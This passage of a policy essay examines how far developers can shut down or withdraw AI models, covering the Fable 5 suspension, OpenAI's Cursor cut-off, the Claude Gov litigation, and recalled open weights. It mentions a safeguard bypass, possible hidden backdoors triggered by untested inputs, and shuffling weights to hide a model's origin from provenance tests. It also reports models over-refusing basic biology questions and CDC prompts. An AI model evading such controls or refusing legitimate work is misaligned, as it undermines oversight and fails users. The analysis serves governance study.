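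The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access through its own services on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds followed soon after.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic had trained it to block the technique that led to the order. Anthropic claimed that the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but conceded that it would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the return that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. A developer that hosts a model can thus change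 every product built on it without switching any of them off.

The episode is good evidence about shutting down a base model and the services that call it. No customer held the weights, so there were no copies to disable outside Anthropic and its cloud partners. It is weaker evidence about hosted fine-tunes, because both models were three days old and there had been little time to fine-tune them. Still, hosted fine-tunes of Fable 5 should have stopped with it, by the reasoning about adapters above.

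### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

The Cursor case was slower and concerned one customer. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited earlier violations by Musk's companies and said Musk had admitted one of them under oath.

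OpenAI could technically have closed Cursor's account in minutes, but its contract and a wish not to strand developers meant the shutdown would take months. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days. During that time Cursor would keep the models it already had but receive no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

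The plan would have removed the access to OpenAI's models that Cursor resold, but even on November 12 users could still have used those models in the editor through their own accounts. OpenAI told users in its help pages that they could enter their own OpenAI account key, install OpenAI's coding extension, or connect through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure. These routes worked for local chat and for tasks on the user's own computer, but not for code completion, agents running in the cloud or other features where Cursor itself supplied the model.

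The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, which had by then become Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed financial terms. The threat of a cut-off may have helped OpenAI get those protections, but the public record doesn't show how the talks went.

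The Cursor case is much weaker evidence about shutdown than the Fable 5 case. It shows that a developer can target one account without affecting others, but that the account holder's own users may still have other ways to reach the models. If OpenAI had wanted to stop a dangerous use of its models inside Cursor, ending the contract would not have been enough.

### What a cut-off leaves behind

Switching off a hosted model stops it from producing new output, but users keep any output they have saved. Code that programmers wrote with OpenAI's models in Cursor would have kept working after November 12. The government acted against Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The suspension could not undo those findings. If the worry is a single dangerous answer, such as a method for an attack, switching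 the model off helps only if the developer does it before someone gets that answer.

Distilled models, like F, also survive. Cutting off the competitor's account stops it from collecting more answers, but the competitor can still train on the answers it has already saved and run the finished model on its own machines. The developer can pursue the competitor for breaking its terms of service, but that takes much longer than disabling an account. This is probably one reason the new agreement with SpaceX covers outputs as well as access.

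A customer whose hosted fine-tune is shut down still has the training examples, which were often the expensive part, and can use them to fine-tune another company's model or an open-weight one. The result won't behave exactly like the old fine-tune, and the customer has to pay for training and testing again. But if the developer shut the fine-tune down because of what the examples taught it, the customer can teach the same thing to a model that the developer doesn't host. TecAdmin recommends that readers tired of forced migrations run open models on their own servers, because nobody can retire those models.

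### The objection that the switch is itself a danger

A working switch may improve safety, but critics of the Fable 5 suspension worried about who besides the developer could use it. A government that can order a company to stop a model can also threaten to do so, and the company may then give way on other matters. Bove mentions the risk that the government could turn Anthropic's models off "whenever it sees fit". He also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

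The way the suspension began and ended gives this fear some support. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the Pentagon in February, when it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also came under pressure when Washington asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

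None of this proves that the government used the security concern as a pretext. The commitments covered testing and information sharing, which are relevant to security, and Anthropic said they extended work it was already doing. But outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because they know the government's reasons mostly through the company that objected to them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the directive removed two models from the market but left the capability that prompted it widely available.

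Customers who depend on one supplier face a more ordinary version of the same problem, with a company in the government's place. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, who wrote after OpenAI's notice that his firm had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI sells a competing coding tool, Codex, and the analyst firm IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI said it withdrew because it distrusted SpaceX. Both explanations could be true, and a customer can't easily tell whether a supplier is protecting the public or its market share.

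Sudden failure can also do harm directly. The Mythos 5 partners, the people Anthropic trusted most with the model, used it to defend computer systems. They lost it for at least two weeks, though they may have been able to go back to older models, which the order did not cover. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the disruption of critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown, but an order that takes effect at once leaves very little time for that.

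On the day of the suspension, Anthropic repeated its view that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said the directive had not met that standard. When it restored the models, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic's acceptance of this government power is more persuasive because, unlike its criticism of the order, it did not obviously serve the company's interests.

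DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in model releases at all, because doing so might leave only a few companies able to release models, but it prefers a predictable process if they do. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also identifies the lack of a set process as the main lesson.

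A statute could address much of the complaint about arbitrary use. It could require written reasons, limit how long an order lasts without review, and let the company challenge the evidence. It would probably have to allow immediate orders in an emergency, with review afterwards, because a three-week hearing would defeat the purpose if the danger were real. A mistaken order could therefore do damage before it was reviewed. The statute would also not address a supplier's own decision to cut off a customer, which is mainly a matter for contracts and competition law.

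A second reply is that a company running a model on its own or rented servers can always stop running it, whether or not a law requires that ability. Laws can only affect who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on a single hosted model than against a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047.

Customers can reduce that reliance, at some cost. Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so most of the product would have kept working without them. A firm like B can prepare and test a second model from another supplier in advance, whereas the owner of a hosted fine-tune would have to train a replacement first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington restrict top models also have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. A customer with enough bargaining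 power can also ask for a copy of the model on its own machines, as the bank does in example C, and the developer then can't easily switch it off.

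## Closed models on systems the developer cannot enter

A developer that keeps a model's weights unpublished may still be unable to switch off every copy. It may deliver the weights to a large customer, or to a contractor or cloud company acting for that customer, to run on a network the developer can't enter. The bank in example C has such a copy. A well-documented real example is Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US national security agencies. In 2026 Anthropic fought the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, in two courts, where one disputed question was whether Anthropic could turn Claude Gov off.

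### How an isolated copy runs

The developer trains the model and hands over the files. The customer or its contractor loads them onto its own machines, tests the model and decides who may log in. Questions and answers then travel only between the users and those machines. If the network has no connection to the internet, the developer can't send the machines a command or see what people ask the model.

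A developer can refuse requests to a model it hosts, but it doesn't receive the requests sent to a model on a customer's system. It also can't change that model alone, because a new version is a new set of weights that someone on the customer's side has to install.

A customer may want a copy for this reason, because the developer can't withdraw it as suddenly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

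### A version built for the government

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts, gives the fullest public account of Claude Gov. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department used Claude Gov from March 2025, through platforms that Anthropic's partners ran. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive claimed that the company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

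Anthropic built Claude Gov itself, so the case is evidence about how a copy's location affects the developer's ability to stop it, but provides little evidence about modifications by outsiders. Still, if Anthropic couldn't stop a variant it had built, it would be no better placed to stop a fine-tune that a contractor made on the same network.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a weaker monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but could not affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores. In 2025 the commercial version, which the government also used in places, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

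### The alleged hidden switch

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform, and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

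The Department justified the designation with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated March 2. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt the Department had crossed one of its limits. He warned that the model might contain backdoors, hidden ways to access it or change what it does. He also thought it could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

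If Michael was right, Anthropic had the kind of control over a remote copy that a shutdown law might require. Anthropic denied having this control in sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said its role in deployment ended when it supplied the model to the Department or a main contractor. After that, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the Department's prompts. The weights were static, so the model could not drift on its own.

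The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to interfere, and by the August 27 ruling it no longer defended the claim. Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government also abandoned the claim in the other court, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

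The Department reported no backdoor in Claude Gov, although it had access to the deployed system, had announced an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions, and had every reason to publicise any backdoor it found. That is strong evidence that Anthropic could not shut the model down. It matters because the technical account came from Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to deny having a hidden switch, and the ruling rested on written evidence rather than an inspection of the machines. It doesn't settle what other developers can do on other customers' networks.

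### A usage policy that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic's remaining control was its usage policy for the Department, which prohibited the two disputed uses. Judge Lin described this as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the Department used the model. The Department's platform partners had agreed to the policy, so after a breach Anthropic might have had a claim against a partner rather than against the agency that misused Claude.

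Anthropic would also have needed to find out about the breach, which the court record shows could be awkward. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael later cited the comment as an example of the company questioning whether the use was proper. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Department he had no objection to it.

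Michael also complained about a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Even if his account is accurate, this was a contractual condition. Anthropic could not have stopped the model if nobody had called, although the model might have refused some requests because of its training.

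A contract may not give the developer final control either. Before the designation, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. When he announced the designation, he declared that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months while the Department moved to another supplier. A government could therefore order a developer to keep supporting the government's copy of a model when the developer wants to shut it down.

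### Trust and future versions

Without the claim about a switch, the government argued instead that AI models are opaque, so Anthropic could secretly alter a future version before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy views. The Department said it could no longer trust Anthropic not to do this, citing the company's hostile public statements and its questions about military use.

Judge Lin replied that the Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, including with prompts that imitate its intended uses. The Department also decides whether to install a new version. As for trust, she noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The designation relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert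 acts, not a supplier's openly stated contract terms. She ruled for Anthropic on that ground and several others, including that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech.

Lin's point about testing is a good answer to the claim that the Department had to act immediately, but it is less reassuring about hidden behaviour in general, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try. A developer could in principle train a model to fail on an input that testers would never think of. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had done this, or that the Department's tests would have missed it. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank that supported the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

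The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to that worry. It heard a separate case about a second designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress had designed this law to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors, and that Hegseth had identified no genuine supply chain risk. On September 25, two of the three judges rejected Anthropic's case in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

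This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the CDC episode, which involved the commercial model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage,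 rather than from a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The rulings do not conflict over access. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the majority found a risk in how Anthropic trained Claude, even if the company could not reach the model after deployment. A developer can thus keep some influence over an isolated copy by training it before delivery to refuse certain requests. But it can't add a refusal when it later discovers a danger, and the customer might remove the existing ones by fine-tuning if it holds unencrypted weights. Even if the refusals remain, they do not shut the model down.

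Both cases may continue. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on October 13, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In California, Lin's permanent injunction against the section 3252 designation was still in force when National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* compared the two outcomes. The government had appealed her earlier, temporary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

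### The customer's own switch

The Department could stop using Claude without Anthropic's help. On March 5 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that, eight months after the designation, a spokesperson confirmed that the Department no longer uses them. Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 in less than five hours. Unloading a model from a machine is quick, so most of the Department's delay probably came from replacing Claude in work that depended on it, and perhaps from the litigation.

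Some civilian agencies acted much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. Such blocks prevent users from reaching the model but do not stop it from running.

If someone found a dangerous flaw in an isolated copy, the developer could warn the customer and ask it to stop running the model. A lawmaker who wanted more could require developers to keep a remote shutdown switch in every copy they deliver. But Michael's memorandum treated a supplier's power to disable the model as a threat to national security, and a bank might see it the same way. Putting the duty on whoever runs the machines would make more sense, but SB 1047 put shutdown duties only on developers and the operators of large computing clusters.

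### Who can stop a copy on a commercial cloud

Ordinary cloud services divide control in less extreme ways.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the copy directly | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rents machines for its own service | The developer or the cloud company | Stop the model itself |
| The cloud company sells the model as part of its own service | The cloud company, and the developer if it has kept access | Stop the model if it has access; otherwise ask the company to withdraw it |
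| A customer rents machines and runs its own copy | The customer or the cloud company | End the customer's licence, if there is one, or ask the cloud company to act |

A cloud company that sells a developer's model needs either a working copy of it or a connection to the developer's servers. If the company relies on a connection, the developer can still refuse requests. If it runs a copy in accounts closed to the developer, the developer is in much the same position as Anthropic was with Claude Gov, though it probably has a closer working relationship with the host. A contract could require the host to withdraw a model within hours of a safety notice. The CDC episode suggests that control can be shared even for a commercial model, since Anthropic needed its partners' help to fix the refusals.

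The cloud company can also stop a model without the developer's consent, so a government that wants one stopped quickly may find it just as useful to send the order to the cloud company.

### Stolen weights

If someone steals a copy of a closed model's weights, the developer has no access to the copy, no contract with the thief and no account to close. It may not know where the copy is, or even that it exists. Shutting down its own service would cut off paying customers without affecting the thief. The developer could sue or go to the police if it identified the thief, and it could ask a cloud company or model hub to help if the copy turned up there. None of this would stop a copy on private machines in a country whose courts won't cooperate.

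Unlike the Department, a thief can't ask a supplier for the next version, so a stolen model will gradually fall behind newer ones. It may still be dangerous for years, and the thief can fine-tune it or publish the weights. Each copy delivered to a customer also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. If a developer gives up its ability to shut the model down to satisfy a bank or an army, it therefore also has to rely on that customer's security.

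## Withdrawing released weights and tracing their derivatives

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer loses control of those copies just as it would if the weights had been stolen. It can still take down its own page on a model hub. Microsoft and the image-generation company Runway have both done this, but other people's copies stayed online each time.

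### From one download to a chain of copies

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes a published model and uploads the result, as with D in the earlier example, and a second volunteer builds on that upload.

| Step | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone downloads the weights | The hub's download count | Further downloads from its own page |
| They keep a private copy | Nothing | Nothing |
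| They fine-tune the copy | Nothing | Nothing |
| They upload the fine-tune to a hub | The new page, if it names the base model or the developer recognises it | Nothing directly, but it can ask the hub to remove the page |
| Someone else fine-tunes that upload and publishes the result | The newer page, if its description leads back to the original | Nothing directly, and it needs a separate request for each page |

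The developer can no longer track the model at the second step, but may be able to find it again at the fourth. A company like E, which keeps its fine-tune private, never reaches the fourth step. Toh and Jain add that attribution and accountability weaken each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model.

Corrections don't reliably reach these copies either. If the developer publishes a repaired version, the old copies keep the flaw unless their owners replace them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that products built on open weights inherit the model's flaws and that the developer can't guarantee anyone will adopt an update.

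The same review finds no way to do a "wholesale rollback" of weights once they are public. It adds, however, that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face makes copies harder to find and is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

### Three attempts to take a model back

The quickest withdrawal was of WizardLM-2, a family of language models that a Microsoft research team published on April 15, 2024 and deleted within hours. In a post the next day, quoted by Android Authority, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which is required before release. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before publication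 and tests whether they can carry out harmful tasks.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded WizardLM 2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it, then uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. One copy, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still online in July 2026 and had 9,808 downloads in the preceding month. The hosting company Featherless also offered this copy as an online service in *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), so people could use the model without downloading it.

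Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child abuse images in the database used to train such models, and had identified this version as the most popular one for making explicit imagery. Another researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it may not have been trying to stop misuse.

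By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years. A community page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, offers a copy last updated nine days after the removal. In November 2025 the page showed 2.36 million downloads. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, complained in Hugging Face's forum that Runway's old address led only to an error page. Another user replied with a link to the community copy.

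The removal could have done more damage to derivatives that depend on the base model, such as separate LoRA adapters. Software that fetches the base from a fixed address fails when the page disappears. The example code for ByteDance's Hyper-SD, a set of add-ons for image generators, pointed to Runway's page. A month after the removal, CaioXapelaum (2024) proposed fixing the code by replacing two lines in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*. This fix would not have worked if no copy of the base had been available.

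The third withdrawal was of VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into long recordings of up to four speakers. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025, and 11 days later announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It removed the text-to-speech code from GitHub. According to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page that offers copies of the model family, Microsoft also withdrew the weights of the larger 7B version. Microsoft kept the smaller 1.5B weights online, and its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 35,100 downloads for them in July 2026.

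Removing the code could have made the remaining weights hard to use, but volunteers had also saved the code, and AEmotion Studio restored it from their version. The 7B weights also survived. Vladiussion's *VibeVoice*, online in August 2026, credits another uploader for the files, so it was copied from another copy. Its description still contains Microsoft's promise to update "this repository" if people report undesired behaviour, although Microsoft doesn't control that page.

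In all three cases the model remained available after the withdrawal. The cases are weaker evidence about whether withdrawal deterred casual users, because nobody counted those who gave up at an error page. The barrier was probably very low for a model as popular as Stable Diffusion 1.5, since a single forum reply was enough to get round it. It may be higher for a model that few people want. Vladiussion's copy had three downloads in its last month, though other copies of the same weights existed.

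Two of the withdrawn models were themselves derivatives. Microsoft built WizardLM-2 on Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, and VibeVoice contains a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Microsoft withdrew its own additions, but the base models stayed available for others to try something similar. A foundation developer that withdrew its base model would face the opposite problem, because derivatives containing complete weights would keep running after the base model's page was taken down.

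### When the hub removes a derivative

Hubs can remove pages that the original developer can't, and they have their own rules for doing so. Stability AI, which had helped fund Stable Diffusion 1.5, once asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page for the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face had no easy way to judge who was right. In a discussion thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, it flagged the page as disputed, said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and invited both companies to comment publicly. Stability AI later withdrew its request, and the page stayed up until Runway removed it.

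Derivatives removed from one hub can also reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archive before the deletions, and that over 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face. Civitai had promised uploaders a short period before removal, which was considerate towards people with legitimate work on the site but also gave everyone time to save the files.

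Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports an even narrower takedown in 2026, in which Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Those labels make the models easy to find, but it is harder to decide which ones break Hugging Face's rules. Some researchers use such models for legitimate security work.

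A developer can also leave old weights available and stop publishing new ones. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates this change at Alibaba to September 2025, when the company launched Qwen3-Max without open weights. Alibaba said it would keep releasing models in smaller sizes. Older Qwen weights and their fine-tunes still circulate, and the number of derivatives has kept growing. This approach doesn't remove existing copies, but it limits what people can build on in future.

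### Finding derivatives that don't name their base

A developer that wants a hub to remove derivatives has to find them first. The easiest way is to search the base-model field that uploaders fill in, but after a withdrawal, even an honestly completed field may not point to the developer's own page. For example, FuturisticVibes published a quantized version of WizardLM-2, *WizardLM-2-8x22B 8.0bpw h8 EXL2*, and named alpindale's copy as the original. A search for models that cite Microsoft's deleted page would miss it.

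Exact copies are easy to identify by checksum, even without any declaration. A checksum is a short code computed from the entire contents of a file. slot-sloop's *frameyard-sd15-base* gives the checksum of its Stable Diffusion 1.5 file so that users can confirm it is unchanged. But changing even one weight produces a different checksum, so this method can't identify modified copies. For example, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers both a file identical to Runway's and a version converted to 16-bit numbers, and the converted file has a different checksum.

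#### Comparing the weights

To find modified copies, an investigator can compare the numbers themselves. One simple measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies each weight in the base by the corresponding weight in the other model, adds up the products and adjusts for the size of the two matrices:

similarity = Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / (√Σwᵢ² × √Σw′ᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is a weight in the base model's matrix W, and w′ᵢ is the weight in the same position in the suspected derivative's matrix W′. Identical matrices score 1. If two unrelated matrices each held n independent random weights centred on zero, their score would typically differ from 0 by about 1/√n. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix used earlier, that is 1/4,096, or 0.00024.

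Fine-tuning normally leaves a much stronger resemblance than that. If it changes W by one-tenth of W's size, in a direction unrelated to W, the similarity is about 0.995. If two such fine-tunes of the same base make unrelated changes, averaging their weights partly cancels those changes and raises the similarity to about 0.998. A merged model can therefore be easier to link to the base than either parent is, but harder to attribute to the right parents. Real weights don't fit these assumptions exactly, so an investigator would also measure how similar known unrelated models are.

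Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple comparison by shuffling the units within each layer. If they rearrange the neighbouring matrices to match, the model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the base model's and the similarity falls to almost zero. A more robust method has to match up the corresponding units before comparing weights.

Casper and colleagues describe work by Horwitz and colleagues that reconstructs a family tree of models from their weights alone. They also cite statistical tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Nikolic and colleagues for whether two models were trained independently.

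One such test uses the arbitrary order of a model's units. If two models were trained independently, unit 12 in one has no special relationship to unit 12 in the other, so shuffling one model's units shouldn't systematically reduce the similarity between the models. An investigator can shuffle them 999 times and measure the similarity each time. If the original order scores higher than every shuffled version, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 1,000. The test would easily detect most fine-tunes that kept the base's order, but it would miss one whose maker had shuffled the units.

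A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high for searching a whole hub. Hugging Face listed about 3.2 million models in October 2026. If an investigator could compare one base model with all of them and none were related, the test would still flag about 3,200. Many models would be ruled out immediately because their designs differ from the base model's, but a search on this scale still needs a much stricter threshold. Investigators also need to know how often a method misses true derivatives, particularly after long fine-tuning or deliberate disguise.

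Even a correct result shows only that two models are related. Two fine-tunes of Llama, for example, resemble each other because they share a base, even though neither was made from the other. The investigator needs upload dates or a comparison with the base to work out which model, if either, came from the other.

#### Recognising a model by its answers

An investigator cannot compare weights when the suspected derivative runs behind someone else's interface, but can send it many prompts and check whether its answers match the base model's more closely than unrelated models' answers do. This evidence is weaker because models trained on similar data can give similar answers. However, it might help identify a distilled model like F, which comparing weights would probably miss.

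Before releasing a model, a developer can add a watermark, a feature meant to identify the model later. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds. One is a distinctive behavior trained into the model, which an investigator who knows about it can check for. Another is a faint pattern in the weights. A third is a signal added to the output as the model generates it, but this depends on special software that a user can turn off. According to the surveys they cite, it is hard to make a watermark that both survives tampering and goes unnoticed.

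Provenance tests can help a developer show a model hub or a court which model a public derivative came from. They don't help with a fine-tune on a private machine that investigators can't query, and finding a derivative doesn't stop it from running.

### California's duty on hosting platforms

From January 1, 2027, section 22757.3.2 of California's Business and Professions Code will prohibit hosting platforms, such as model hubs, from knowingly making available generative AI systems that lack the disclosures required by state law. These disclosures identify images, video and audio as AI-made, so the rule would not cover a fine-tune that only writes text, even if someone had removed all its safeguards.

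The rule could matter for VibeVoice. According to the model's description, every recording contains an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark. If a volunteer fine-tuned the model, removed both and uploaded the result, a hub covered by the law could not knowingly keep offering it.

Much depends on the word "knowingly". Casper and colleagues note that platforms hosting very many models already struggle to identify those that break their own rules. The wording doesn't obviously require a hub to test every upload, and a hub can't rely on a model's description, which may have been copied from an earlier version. But if the original developer sent a hub recordings from an unmarked derivative, the hub would find it hard to claim ignorance. The developer still couldn't shut the derivative down itself, but it would have a stronger case for a takedown.

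The duty affects distribution, so copies that people already have will keep working. It also has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A hub could comply while offering an image generator that produces abusive pictures, as long as the generator marks them correctly, although other laws might apply. The hub would still have to remove a harmless tool without the markings.

### Deciding before release

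If withdrawal works this badly, developers should find a model's dangers before publishing it. The WizardLM-2 team said it was quickly completing the test it had missed, but a bad result would have come too late to affect the copies already in circulation.

Testing a model as released is not enough, because users may change it. Toh and Jain argue that a model that passes its safety evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed it, and nobody is required to test them before using them. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models need tests beyond those used for closed models, to account for fine-tuning by malicious users.

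Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test what others could turn it into by fine-tuning a copy on harmful material and measuring whether the result is capable enough to cause serious harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the modified versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

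These tests can miss problems because nobody can try every combination of fine-tuning settings and other changes, such as merging a model, removing parts of it or compressing it. A developer's budget for attacks may also be smaller than the combined effort of everyone who downloads the model. A model that looks safe in testing may be less safe once someone connects it to new tools such as a search engine. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document that contained the answer.

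Staged release is meant to catch some problems while the developer can still reverse its decision. The developer might first give outside auditors full access, then open the model to a limited group of testers, then to the public through a hosted service, and publish the weights last. One stage could be a hosted fine-tuning service. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using one this way would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it would learn more from realistic misuse. The developer would have to tolerate some harmful fine-tunes, but it could switch them off because they would run on its own servers.

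A developer could also publish most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. Users could run part of the model themselves, but the developer could stop the whole model by withholding its part. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and it isn't well understood how much harder this becomes with larger ones. The constant communication between the two parts also makes the model slower.

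Staged release gives the developer time and information, but the developer still can't undo the final release of the weights. Attackers can behave well during the trial and wait for that release. Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models should not have publicly downloadable weights at all, and that less capable ones should be as open as their risks allow. They propose that independent bodies assign models to levels of access, based partly on whether safeguards still work after harmful fine-tuning.

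### Comparing a release with what is already available

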